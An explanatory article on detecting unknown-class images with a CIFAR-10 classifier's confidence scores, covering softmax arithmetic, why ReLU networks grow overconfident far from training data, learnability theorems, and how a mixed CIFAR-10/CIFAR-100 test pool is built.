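# Detecting images from unknown classes with a ten-class classifier's confidence scores

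## A ten-class classifier and an image from none of its classes

An image classifier is a computer program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which engineers train by adjusting the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels on many example pictures. A network trained on ten kinds of object returns one of those ten labels for every picture, even a picture of something else. Researchers call the task of catching such pictures out-of-distribution detection or open-set recognition. A common approach gives each prediction a numerical confidence score and sets aside predictions with low scores. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes the aim as a model that can answer "I don't know", and adds that most models in practical use lack this ability.

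A classifier that confidently labels organisms from unknown classes can distort the counts in a plankton survey. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) tested classifiers that correctly labelled 96 to 98 percent of images of organisms from their known classes. When an organism belonged to none of those classes, the classifiers still gave their chosen label an average probability of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the dataset. In one dataset, half of the unknown organisms received a probability above 0.90. The wrong labels were also concentrated in certain classes, with bivalves tending to be labelled as gastropods, so a sample full of bivalves would inflate the gastropod count.

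### From pixels to a label

Much of the research on this problem uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists its ten classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. An image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, and "truck" covers only big trucks. Neither covers pickup trucks, so a photograph of a pickup belongs to none of the ten classes, though many people would call it a truck.

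Suppose someone shrinks a photograph of a raccoon to 32 by 32 pixels and feeds it to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The 3,072 numbers pass through the network's layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. The last layer puts out ten numbers, one per class. These are the logits. A logit can be positive or negative, and a higher one favours its class. A function called softmax then turns the ten logits into ten positive numbers. For class k with logit z_k, the softmax output is

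p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_10)).

The classifier labels the image with the class that has the largest output. The logits below are invented to show the arithmetic, and the other columns are calculated from them and rounded.

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | −1 | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| automobile | −2 | 0.14 | 0.000 |
| bird | 1 | 2.72 | 0.006 |
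| cat | 4 | 54.60 | 0.115 |
| deer | 1 | 2.72 | 0.006 |
| dog | 6 | 403.43 | 0.853 |
| frog | 0 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| horse | 2 | 7.39 | 0.016 |
| ship | −2 | 0.14 | 0.000 |
| truck | −1 | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| Total | | 472.86 | 1.000 |

The classifier labels the raccoon a dog, with an output of 0.853. Each output is one class's share of the total, so the ten outputs add up to one whatever the picture shows, and there is no eleventh output for "none of these". The outputs also don't reflect whether the logits are low overall. Subtracting 10 from every logit in the table would lower "dog" to −4 but leave the softmax outputs unchanged, because each exponential would shrink by the same factor as the total. The closest the outputs can come to "none of these" is 0.1 for every class, but a picture that resembled all ten classes equally would produce the same outputs, and the program would still return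 a label.

A known-class image is a test image that belongs to one of the ten classes, and an unknown-class image is one that belongs to none. The category depends only on what the image shows, so a cat that the network mislabels "dog" is still a known-class image. An image of a raccoon is an unknown-class image, and any label the network gives it is wrong because a raccoon belongs to none of the ten classes.

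### A new class, or a known class that looks different

Researchers usually call images from known classes "in-distribution" and images from unknown classes "out-of-distribution". These terms are broader than necessary, because test images can differ from training images in two ways, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as independent axes. Semantic shift means that new categories appear, as when a system with no bicycle category is shown a bicycle. Covariate shift means that the categories stay the same but other features change, as when the same system has to work at night.

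A blurred photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts it as in-distribution because "dog" is still the right answer and the classifier should still give it. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also places changes of artistic style under covariate shift, along with adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. A sharp photograph of a raccoon may match the training set in picture quality, but none of the ten labels is right for it.

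An image can differ from the training data and still belong to one of the classifier's classes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears and is shown a breed of ape missing from its training data. "Ape" is still the correct label. They point out that how much variation makes an image an "outlier" is a matter of opinion, but whether the classifier's label is wrong is not. They also object to testing confidence scores on new classes alone, since classifiers in real use also fail on blurred images, new cameras and unfamiliar breeds. That objection applies to any test that adds only unknown-class images to CIFAR-10. A good result on such a test is no evidence that the same score would flag a misclassified photo of a dog in fog.

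### Scores and thresholds

A confidence score is any single number attached to a prediction, where a higher number means a more trustworthy label. Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, note that it need not be a probability, as long as a user can filter out the most uncertain predictions with a threshold. The system keeps the label if the score reaches the threshold and rejects it otherwise. After a rejection, a medical system might pass the scan to a doctor, and a self-driving car might slow down. Some papers use a score that rises as the image looks less familiar, which only reverses the rule's direction.

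The simplest score is the largest of the ten softmax outputs in the table. It is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), or the softmax response in some papers. The MSP for the invented raccoon is 0.853, so a threshold of 0.9 rejects the label "dog" and a threshold of 0.8 accepts it.

With ten classes, the MSP can never fall below 0.1, the value it takes when all the shares are equal. In practice, most values are close to 1. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers against copying, reports a median top probability above 0.99999 for a CIFAR-10 network, so a prediction with an MSP of 0.99 is in the less confident half for that network. The everyday meaning of "ninety-nine percent sure" is therefore a poor guide to where to set the threshold.

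### Three jobs that one number may have to do

Papers on confidence scores have at least three aims, often with similar names, and a score can work for one but fail at another.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, give the usual definition of calibration, which is that a fraction s of the predictions with score s should be correct. For example, nine in ten predictions scored 0.9 should be correct. To measure calibration error, researchers sort predictions into bins by score, find the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

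Filtering requires correct predictions to score higher than wrong ones, which calibration does not guarantee. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier that labelled 90.4 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If it gave every prediction a score of 0.904, it would be perfectly calibrated on those images but useless as a filter, because any threshold would keep all the predictions or none. If it instead gave every correct prediction 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50, a threshold between the two scores would filter perfectly despite terrible calibration. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that calibration and ranking are independent requirements, and that a user who only wants to reject doubtful cases needs the ranking. The experiments by Chen and colleagues gave a similar result, in that temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, left filtering performance essentially unchanged.

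The MSP also cannot be calibrated on a batch of unknown-class images. Any label the classifier gives these images is wrong, so a calibrated score would be zero, but the MSP of a ten-class classifier cannot go below 0.1.

The second job, called failure prediction or misclassification detection, is to spot mistakes on images from known classes. A classifier with 90.4 percent accuracy misclassifies about 960 of 10,000 known-class test images, and a good confidence score is lower for those images than for the rest.

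The third job, detecting unknown classes, means separating all known-class images from all unknown-class ones, whether or not the classifier labelled the known ones correctly. A single score can't serve both this job and failure prediction when the classifier mislabels a known-class image. A cat labelled "dog", for example, should score low for failure prediction because the label is wrong, but high for detecting unknown classes because cat is one of the ten classes.

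The conflict also appears in measurements. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network twice on CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with a hundred classes, once in the standard way and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another. The CutMix network was better than the standard one at telling its known classes from handwritten digits, but worse at ranking its own mistakes below its correct answers. Zhu and colleagues found that many popular methods for calibration, and many for detecting unknown classes, made failure prediction worse. They suggest that calibration methods often just lower the average confidence until it matches the accuracy, while methods for detecting unknown classes tend to leave correctly labelled images with too little confidence. Both effects narrow the confidence gap between right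 and wrong answers on known classes.

Which job matters depends on the user. Someone who acts on the label cares whether it is wrong and may not care why. This is a reason to test both kinds of error together, as Li and colleagues recommend. Someone looking for new species cares about the unknown classes in particular.

### How the question took shape

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formalized the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, published online in November 2012, before deep networks dominated image recognition. They observed that almost all experiments until then had been "closed set", meaning that every class in the test was also in the training data. They argued that a classifier must be able to reject an image as well as return the most likely class. In their example, a support vector machine, which separates classes with a flat boundary, labels everything on one side "dog",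 including a raccoon, however far it lies from any dog in the training set. They called this danger open space risk, roughly the share of the "dog" region that lies far from any known example, and proposed a second boundary to shrink the region.

They also gave a measure of how open a test is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)).

Openness is zero when the training, testing and target classes are the same ten. If the test adds a hundred unknown classes while the training and target classes stay the same, openness is 1 − √(20/120), or about 59 percent. The formula uses only the number of classes, so openness doesn't depend on how much the unknown classes look like the known ones.

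Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, extended the idea to deep networks with OpenMax, an added layer that estimates the probability that an input comes from an unknown class, in effect giving a ten-class classifier an eleventh output.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how well the MSP alone could detect mistakes and, separately, unknown inputs. The paper made the MSP the standard point of comparison. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an average MSP of 80 percent on images it misclassified and 72 percent on photographs of scenes, which belong to none of the ten classes. These averages are badly misleading if read as probabilities of being right. Still, a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen mistake 93 percent of the time, and a CIFAR-10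 image had a higher MSP than a scene 95 percent of the time. The test with scenes was fairly easy, because whole scenes look little like CIFAR-10's single objects.

Chen and colleagues consider what a CIFAR-10 model does with an image from outside its ten classes. They reason that its prediction will certainly be wrong, so a good confidence score should be low, as it should be for an ordinary mistake. They therefore pool known-class and unknown-class images and test whether the score separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

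The result depends on each part of that test. The classifier comes first because its training determines how high its outputs are for images from none of its classes. Next come the pool of images, which Chen and colleagues draw from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the ROC curve, a graph of how well a score sorts the pool. Some scores are simple formulas applied to the classifier's outputs or its last layer, and others come from a meta-model, a second model that learns to predict the classifier's mistakes. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. All of this assumes a detector that has seen only the ten classes, and the final variation trains it on other images as well.

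## Why the classifier can be confident about an image it has no class for

The invented raccoon received a softmax output of 0.853 for "dog". Real classifiers often give images from unknown classes outputs that high, for several reasons. Softmax turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. In the most common type of network, the logits can also grow without limit as an input moves away from the training images. Finally, the base classifier, the network that sorts images into the ten known classes, learns only the features it uses to tell those classes apart, and these may not distinguish a raccoon from a dog.

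### How softmax turns a small lead into a high probability

Dividing one softmax output by another cancels the total they share, which leaves

p_i / p_j = exp(z_i − z_j).

Only the gap between the two logits matters, and each extra unit of gap multiplies the ratio by about 2.72. The raccoon's logit for "dog" was 2 above its logit for "cat", so "dog" received about 7.4 times as much probability. If one logit leads the other nine by the same margin m, the largest output is

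p = 1 / (1 + 9 exp(−m)).

| Lead over the other nine logits | Largest softmax output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.451 |
| 4 | 0.858 |
| 6 | 0.978 |
| 8 | 0.997 |

Training increases the top logit's lead over the others. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, penalizes the network by the negative logarithm of the output it gives the correct class. Once the network ranks the correct class first for a training image, multiplying all ten logits by a number above one reduces the penalty further. Doubling the raccoon's logits would raise the output for "dog" from 0.853 to 0.982 without changing the order of the classes.

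Hendrycks and Gimpel blamed the exponential in the softmax function for much of the overconfidence they saw in 2016. They fed Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its maximum softmax probability (MSP) averaged 91 percent. On typeface characters, it averaged 92 percent. The noise still tended to score lower than real digits, with an AUC of 0.90. The AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen known-class image scores above a randomly chosen unknown-class one, and pure guessing would give 0.5.

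A confident prediction requires a much larger logit for one class than for the others. Softmax only converts the differences between logits into probabilities, so it can't be the whole explanation. If noise produced ten nearly equal logits, the largest probability would be close to 0.1.

### Logits that grow with the input

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of networks almost always become highly confident in one class if the input moves far enough from the training data. Many networks apply ReLU, the rectified linear unit, between layers. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

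As long as the same units stay positive, a ReLU network only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants, so each logit is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant. That function changes when a unit switches on or off. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one linear function per logit in each region.

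Now take an input x and multiply every pixel value by a growing number α. The input moves along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one and stays there. From that point on, the logit for class k is

z_k = α s_k + a_k,

where the slope s_k and the constant a_k no longer change. If class c has the largest slope, its softmax output is

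p_c = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(s_k − s_c) + a_k − a_c)),

with the sum running over the other nine classes. Every difference s_k − s_c is negative, so every term in the sum shrinks towards zero as α grows, and p_c approaches one.

The proof works only if the largest slope is unique. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which limits ties to a negligible set of directions. They consider this assumption very weak for a normally trained network. Recalibrating the softmax doesn't help under this assumption, because dividing all the logits by a constant only slows their growth. A rejection threshold on the MSP doesn't help either.

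The result depends on the architecture. The same paper proves that radial basis function networks assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes for inputs far from all the training points, because each training point's contribution to the output fades with distance.

The theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Its proof requires the scaling factor α to grow without bound, but pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, usually rescaled to 0 and 1. To test how much of the effect survives in images, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network assigned some class 99.9 percent probability to each one. The median scaling factor was 8.1. Most of the scaled inputs had left the valid range, so they clipped every value to between 0 and 1. The network's confidence was still above 95 percent for 99.9 percent of the resulting images.

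Those images are valid but unusual. With a factor of 8.1, the cut sets about 88 percent of the values in uniform noise to the maximum, which leaves a nearly white square with coloured specks. In another test, the researchers started from smoothed noise and searched for nearby images that raised confidence the most. The average MSP on the resulting images rounded to 1.000. The same network averaged 0.825 on the noise before the search, 0.764 on CIFAR-100 images and 0.949 on its own CIFAR-10 test images.

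Meaningless images with nearly total confidence therefore exist within the pixel range, and someone who looks for them can find them. This rules out treating a high MSP as a guarantee that an image is familiar. It says much less about ordinary photographs from unknown classes, which nobody has scaled or altered to raise the network's confidence. (Nor does the theorem strictly cover the digit classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel, which used a smooth relative of ReLU.)

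### Training rewards only what separates the known classes

A raccoon photograph has the same range of brightness as a dog photograph, so its high score needs another explanation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the score to how the classifier is trained. A network's last hidden layer produces a list of numbers, called features, from which the final layer computes the logits. Training adjusts these features to separate the ten known classes. It gives the network no reason to learn a feature that distinguishes raccoons from dogs unless that feature also helps to separate two of the ten classes, so a raccoon and a dog may get nearly the same features. If the features match, the logits match too, and no score computed from either can distinguish the images.

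Li, Lu and colleagues also argue that the scores don't measure whether an image comes from a known class, which is what a user who wants to detect unknown classes needs to know. Some scores measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, but an image can have familiar features and belong to no known class. Others, including the MSP, measure how much doubt the logits leave about which known label fits, but an image from a known class can also leave the label in doubt. They conclude that using a classifier trained only on known classes to detect unknown ones is "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix".

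A network can classify images from its known classes accurately and still fail to distinguish them from images of an unknown class. In one small example, an 18-layer network trained on just three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached an accuracy of 0.95. When it was shown dogs, a plot of its features placed them almost exactly on top of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far an image's features lie from the nearest class in the training data, separated dogs from the known classes with an AUC of only 0.537. In another example, a small network trained on automobiles and trucks confidently labelled clear pictures of dogs as trucks. Its confidence on dogs was nearly identical to its confidence on real trucks.

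These examples show that the failure can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens with all ten classes. A network whose only animal class is cats can identify them by fur alone. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, so a network trained on all ten has to learn differences between cats, dogs, deer and horses, and some of those differences may also distinguish a raccoon. The plot shows only two dimensions of the features, and the AUC is for only one score, so neither proves that the features contain no information about dogs.

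The opposite error, low confidence in an image from a known class, appears in tests on ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, so several labels may be right. Li, Lu and colleagues used human annotations to identify these images and found that networks were less confident about them than about other known-class images. When logit-based scores were used to distinguish these ambiguous images from images of unknown classes, the AUC fell to about 0.6.

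A low score on an ambiguous image from a known class is an error when detecting unknown classes, but it helps filter out wrong labels if the classifier has mislabeled the image. A confident label on an image from an unknown class is harmful for both tasks. In the ImageNet tests, pictures of striped textures received about as much confidence as ordinary known-class images, and the scores based on logits did little better than chance at detecting them.

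### How much information the features hold

Detection can be poor because the features lack the necessary information or because the score uses that information badly. To tell which, Li, Lu and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate known-class from unknown-class images using features from labelled examples of both. They then tested it on images it had not seen. Ordinary detectors are not trained on labelled images from the unknown classes, so they treat the oracle's AUC as a proxy for the best that any score based on those features could achieve. They call the gap between the oracle's AUC and a perfect AUC of 1 irreducible error.

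The oracle could not clearly separate known from unknown images when the unknown classes were chosen to be hard to distinguish from ImageNet's. Even for the largest network in the study, trained on internet-scale data, the shortfall was more than 5 percentage points. Calling this shortfall irreducible is too strong, because the oracle was linear and used only the last hidden layer. A more flexible classifier might do better with the same features. Earlier layers may also retain details that the last one discards, and the meta-models of Chen and colleagues use those layers.

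The standard scores performed much worse than the oracle, which suggests a second problem. Most directions in the feature space do little to distinguish known from unknown images, and they add noise to any distance computed from all directions. The researchers kept only some of the directions, using the unknown-class images to choose how many. This raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For one network, however, the directions that worked best for one set of unknown classes made detection worse on two others. A designer who has seen only known-class images cannot tell which directions will matter.

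One possible solution is to measure the uncertainty that comes from having limited training data. Several methods are designed to do this, such as training a group of networks and checking whether they agree. Li, Lu and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, while unknown classes remain as common as before. In their test, they trained a final layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks and tracked the uncertainty in its weights. Detection got worse with more training data, until its performance approached that of an ordinary network.

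Another approach is to drop the classifier and model how probable each image is among the training images. The same authors give a one-dimensional example of why this can also fail. Suppose known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate model of the known inputs is the bell curve centred on 0. Using its density as the score gives an AUC of about 0.855, because inputs far to the left score as low as inputs far to the right, although the unknown inputs lie mainly on the right. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it a very poor description of the known inputs but raises the AUC to about 0.921, the best possible value here. The ideal score depends on the ratio between the known and unknown densities, and only the known density can be estimated from the known inputs.

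### Why the scores still work on most unknown images

A score that measures the wrong thing can still be useful if it usually rises and falls with the right one. Li, Lu and colleagues accept that existing methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, and that the MSP remains competitive with more complicated scores. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was confident on altered noise, but it still separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images with an AUC of 0.856. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports detection scores of 75 to 99 percent for softmax confidence across datasets and architectures.

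That paper's explanation is that deep networks trained on complicated tasks learn features that respond to patterns useful in training and filter out much of the rest. An unfamiliar image tends to contain fewer of those patterns, so its logits stay closer together and its MSP is lower. Diagrams of overconfidence usually show a different case, a simple classifier in two dimensions, where points far from the training data fall deep inside one class's region.

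This account fits with the argument about what training rewards, since both start from the fact that a network keeps what helps with its own classes and discards the rest. The network tends to be less certain about an unknown image that has none of the known classes' patterns, but it can be fully confident if the image shares the decisive patterns of one class, as dogs did with cats in the three-class network. How well confidence scores detect unknown images therefore depends on which unknown classes appear, so a high AUC on one collection of them is weak evidence of a high AUC on another.

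A detector with a good AUC can also miss many unknown images. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks with an MSP threshold that accepted 95 percent of known-class images. The threshold also accepted 66.5 percent of unknown images, averaged over the networks and three sets of unknown images.

The misspecification argument therefore shows that these scores come with no guarantee and that some failures will survive any change of formula, but not how common those failures are. Their frequency has to be measured, and the measurements have their own faults. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) finds a similar gap between oracles and ordinary detectors on a different group of tests. But it traces part of the failure on one widely used benchmark to a mistake in its construction, which had placed a class from the training data among the supposed unknowns. Correcting the mistake raised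 the AUC from 0.326, well below chance, to 0.911, so the original value wasn't caused by a limit on what a classifier can learn.

### What learning theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, looked for mathematical guarantees for procedures that train a detector using only known-class data. The detector must label known-class images and flag unknown ones. They call a pairing of one source of known images with one source of unknown images a domain. Detection is learnable over a set of domains if some procedure's average error approaches the lowest possible error as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every domain in the set. Otherwise, no procedure offers that guarantee over the whole set, though one may still work well on a particular domain.

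Their first obstacle is overlap, which means that some inputs could come from either source. Let α be the share of unknown images at test time. The procedure never sees unknown images, so the detector it produces cannot depend on α. Its expected error is

(1 − α) × (error on known images) + α × (error on unknown images),

which is a straight line when plotted against α. The lowest possible error need not be straight. In the extreme case where the two sources produce identical images, the best detector accepts everything when unknown images are the minority and rejects everything when they are the majority. Its error is the smaller of α and 1 − α, so the graph rises to a peak of one half and falls again. No straight line can follow it for every α.

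Fang and colleagues prove that overlap between known and unknown images makes detection unlearnable if some available detectors have essentially no error on the known images alone and some have essentially no error on the unknown images alone. The first condition fails if the known classes overlap with one another, because no detector can then label all the known images correctly. They conjecture that detection may be learnable in some of those cases. However, detection is not learnable across all possible domains for any family of detectors in which at least two flag different images.

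Removing the overlap is not enough. Detection remains unlearnable over the set of all domains without overlap under three conditions:

- for every input, at least one detector in the family flags it as unknown;
- the family has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility that is finite for ordinary neural networks;
- there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector in the family can accept.

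For fully connected networks, including those that use the MSP as their score, the authors show that a suitable architecture exists if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that requirement, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^7398 different images. But the authors also show that, when there is a single known class, the family of detectors must include almost every possible way of dividing those images into known and unknown.

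Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the analysis to the AUC and close most of this loophole. If d is the VC dimension of the comparisons a network can make between pairs of images, and the network can be set to rank any chosen image lowest, then learning is impossible over all domains without overlap whenever the number of possible images is at least

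(28d + 14) log(14d + 7).

With 10^7398 possible images, that covers any network small enough to store on a computer.

The set of all domains without overlap is extremely broad, though. It includes a source that produces only one unknown image, which differs from a dog photograph by one level of brightness in one pixel. If a fixed gap separates the unknown images from the known ones, the space of inputs is closed and bounded, and the known classes are themselves learnable, a detector based on the nearest training images is guaranteed to approach the best possible error. Fang and colleagues classify CIFAR-10 against handwritten digits as a problem with distant unknowns, and CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 as one with near unknowns, where overlap is possible and detection "may be not learnable". They leave the theory of near unknowns open, so their theorems do not show that the CIFAR-100 test is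 impossible.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the guarantee by letting the amount of training data needed vary from one domain to another. They prove that the absence of overlap is still not enough, because every procedure has some domain without overlap on which its expected error is at least α(1 − α), or 25 percent when half the images are unknown. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would suffice when a perfect detector exists. The counterexample uses detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. However many numbers the training data contain, there is no way to tell from them whether a missing number is the forbidden one or hasn't come up yet.

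If the size of the gap is known, a simple detector meets the relaxed guarantee. It accepts any input within that distance of a training example and rejects everything else. It never accepts an unknown input, and it wrongly rejects fewer known ones as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove positive results without a fixed gap, for cases where the sources don't overlap and the density of one of them changes smoothly. They suggest that practical methods may succeed because real images have properties like these.

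A detector that relies on distance needs a gap between known and unknown classes in the space where it measures that distance. Photographs of dogs and cats differ, but the three-class network of Li, Lu and colleagues gave them overlapping features, so more photographs of cats would not help a detector that measures distance between those features.

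## How the mixed test pool is built

Chen and colleagues combine the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100. The classifier gives each of the 20,000 images one of its ten labels, and the researchers rank the images in a single list by confidence score. Neither the classifier nor the score uses information about which dataset an image came from.

Chen and colleagues trained the classifier on 30,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They set aside 10,000 for training the meta-model that predicts the classifier's mistakes and 10,000 for tuning. The smaller training set lowered accuracy to 90.4 percent, from the 92.5 percent reported for the same network in the standard setup. This accuracy determines how the pool splits into three groups.

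| Group | Images | Share of the pool | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, classified correctly | 9,040 | 45.2% | right |
| Known class, misclassified | 960 | 4.8% | wrong |
| Unknown class | 10,000 | 50.0% | wrong |

A good score ranks the 9,040 correct predictions above the other 10,960. Unknown-class images make up 91 percent of those wrong predictions, so the result depends far more on the scores given to raccoons than on those given to misclassified cats. In another version of the experiment, Chen and colleagues trained with wrong labels on 30 percent of the images, and accuracy fell to 77.4 percent. The pool then held 2,260 misclassified known-class images, which were still only 18 percent of the wrong predictions.

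### Whether every CIFAR-100 image is unknown

The table assumes that no CIFAR-100 image shows one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Chen and colleagues call the two sets of labels "completely disjoint", and the class list published by Krizhevsky confirms that none of the 100 CIFAR-100 class names is also a CIFAR-10 class. The 100 classes form 20 groups of five, and each class has 100 test images. Raccoon is one of the classes, so the pool contains 100 real raccoon images like the invented example. Some other classes resemble the known ones. Wolf and fox are similar to dog, and bus and pickup truck are similar to automobile and truck.

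Papers disagree on whether CIFAR-100's pickup trucks belong to CIFAR-10's "truck" class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) lists "truck" as a class that both datasets share, which would make 1 percent of CIFAR-100 known. Krizhevsky's definition contradicts this because it limits CIFAR-10's trucks to big trucks. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) tabulates the search keywords behind the images, which include dump truck, delivery truck, garbage truck and trailer truck. *OODformer* (2021) describes the datasets as sharing no class, but describes "truck" and "pickup truck" as sharing attributes.

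Some images don't fit the class definitions neatly. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 and looked for the CIFAR-10 test images whose features lay closest to its training classes. Some of these images had the wrong label in CIFAR-10: a fox labelled "cat", a kangaroo labelled "deer" and a tractor labelled "truck". Others fell between categories. CIFAR-10's automobiles and CIFAR-100's buses both include many vans, and similar vehicles appear among CIFAR-10's trucks and CIFAR-100's pickup trucks.

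A score computed only from the images has no basis for ranking such images correctly. Suppose the classifier labels two similar photographs of foxes, one from each dataset, as "cat". If CIFAR-10 lists the first as a cat, that prediction counts as correct and should score high, while the prediction for the second counts as wrong and should score low, even though the photographs look alike.

The doubtful vehicle classes, bus and pickup truck, supply only 200 test images, or 1.8 percent of the wrong predictions in the pool. Even if all 200 scored above every correct prediction, they would lower the AUC by less than 0.02. Fort and colleagues give examples of mislabelled images but don't say how many there are, so the effect of those images can't be bounded in the same way.

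The researchers also measured how well a person could do the task. One of them looked at 3,780 images, drawn with equal probability from the two test sets, and clicked on those that seemed to belong to a CIFAR-10 class. The AUC was 0.959. Because the answers were yes-or-no and the mix was even, this means the tester misjudged about 4 percent of the images. The researchers do not present this as the best a person could do, and a network first trained on a much larger image collection scored higher in the same paper, at 0.985.

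Other researchers have removed the classes they consider too similar to those in CIFAR-10. *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks* (2018) leaves out both vehicle groups and three groups of mammals. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) keeps only 50 classes, from categories such as flowers, fruit, household items and insects.

| Source | Treatment of CIFAR-100 | Test images in the classes kept |
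|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | all classes unknown | 10,000 |
| *Out-distribution training* | five groups removed | 7,500 |
| *Don't Collapse Your Features* | 50 classes kept | about 5,000 |

Removing vans and pickups makes the test's labels more accurate, but removing foxes mostly makes the test easier. A fox is correctly labeled as unknown because it is not a dog, even if it looks like one at 32 by 32 pixels. Both reduced sets also leave out the raccoon. A high AUC on the 50 remaining classes is therefore little evidence of how well a CIFAR-10 classifier detects the unknown animals it is most likely to confuse with its own classes.

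### Why the shared source matters

Krizhevsky and colleagues took both datasets from a larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. The photographs have the same size and format, so a detector can't succeed just by relying on differences in camera or resizing method.

*CSI* (2020), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, provides a simple check. Its authors wrote a score that involves no neural network and measures only how smooth an image is. For each image x, they add up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels to get the total variation, TV(x). The score is

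| TV(x) − average TV of the training images |,

where the outer bars mean absolute value. Images that are much rougher or much smoother than the training photographs get a high score and count as unknown. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, the results were as follows.

| Unknown images | AUC |
|---|---|
| LSUN (scenes), older resized version | 0.957 |
| ImageNet, older resized version | 0.905 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.859 |
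| ImageNet, resized again by the authors | 0.528 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.521 |
| LSUN, resized again by the authors | 0.441 |

Smoothness is almost useless for recognizing CIFAR-100 images. This rules out one obvious low-level difference between the two datasets, though there may be others.

The two highest values come from damaged images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced test sets made by cropping or shrinking pictures from LSUN and from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. *CSI* reported that a faulty resizing operation had left artificial noise in the shrunken versions. When pictures from the same sources were resized properly, the smoothness score fell to about chance. A detector could therefore do very well on the older sets by responding to the noise rather than to what the pictures show. Zhang and colleagues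 excluded both sets from OpenOOD v1.5 for this reason.

The pool still includes SVHN, although smoothness alone gives an AUC of 0.859 on it. Unlike the noise, SVHN's smoothness may be a real property of house-number photographs, but a good result on SVHN is weak evidence that a detector can recognize unfamiliar objects.

### Near and far unknowns

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues test a CIFAR-10 classifier on six sets of unknown images in two groups. The near unknowns are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which mostly show specific objects, as CIFAR-10 does. The far unknowns are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures (Textures) and scenes (Places365). They compare the known images with each unknown set separately, then average the AUCs within each group. Chen and colleagues' pool has only near unknowns, so easy digits cannot improve its result.

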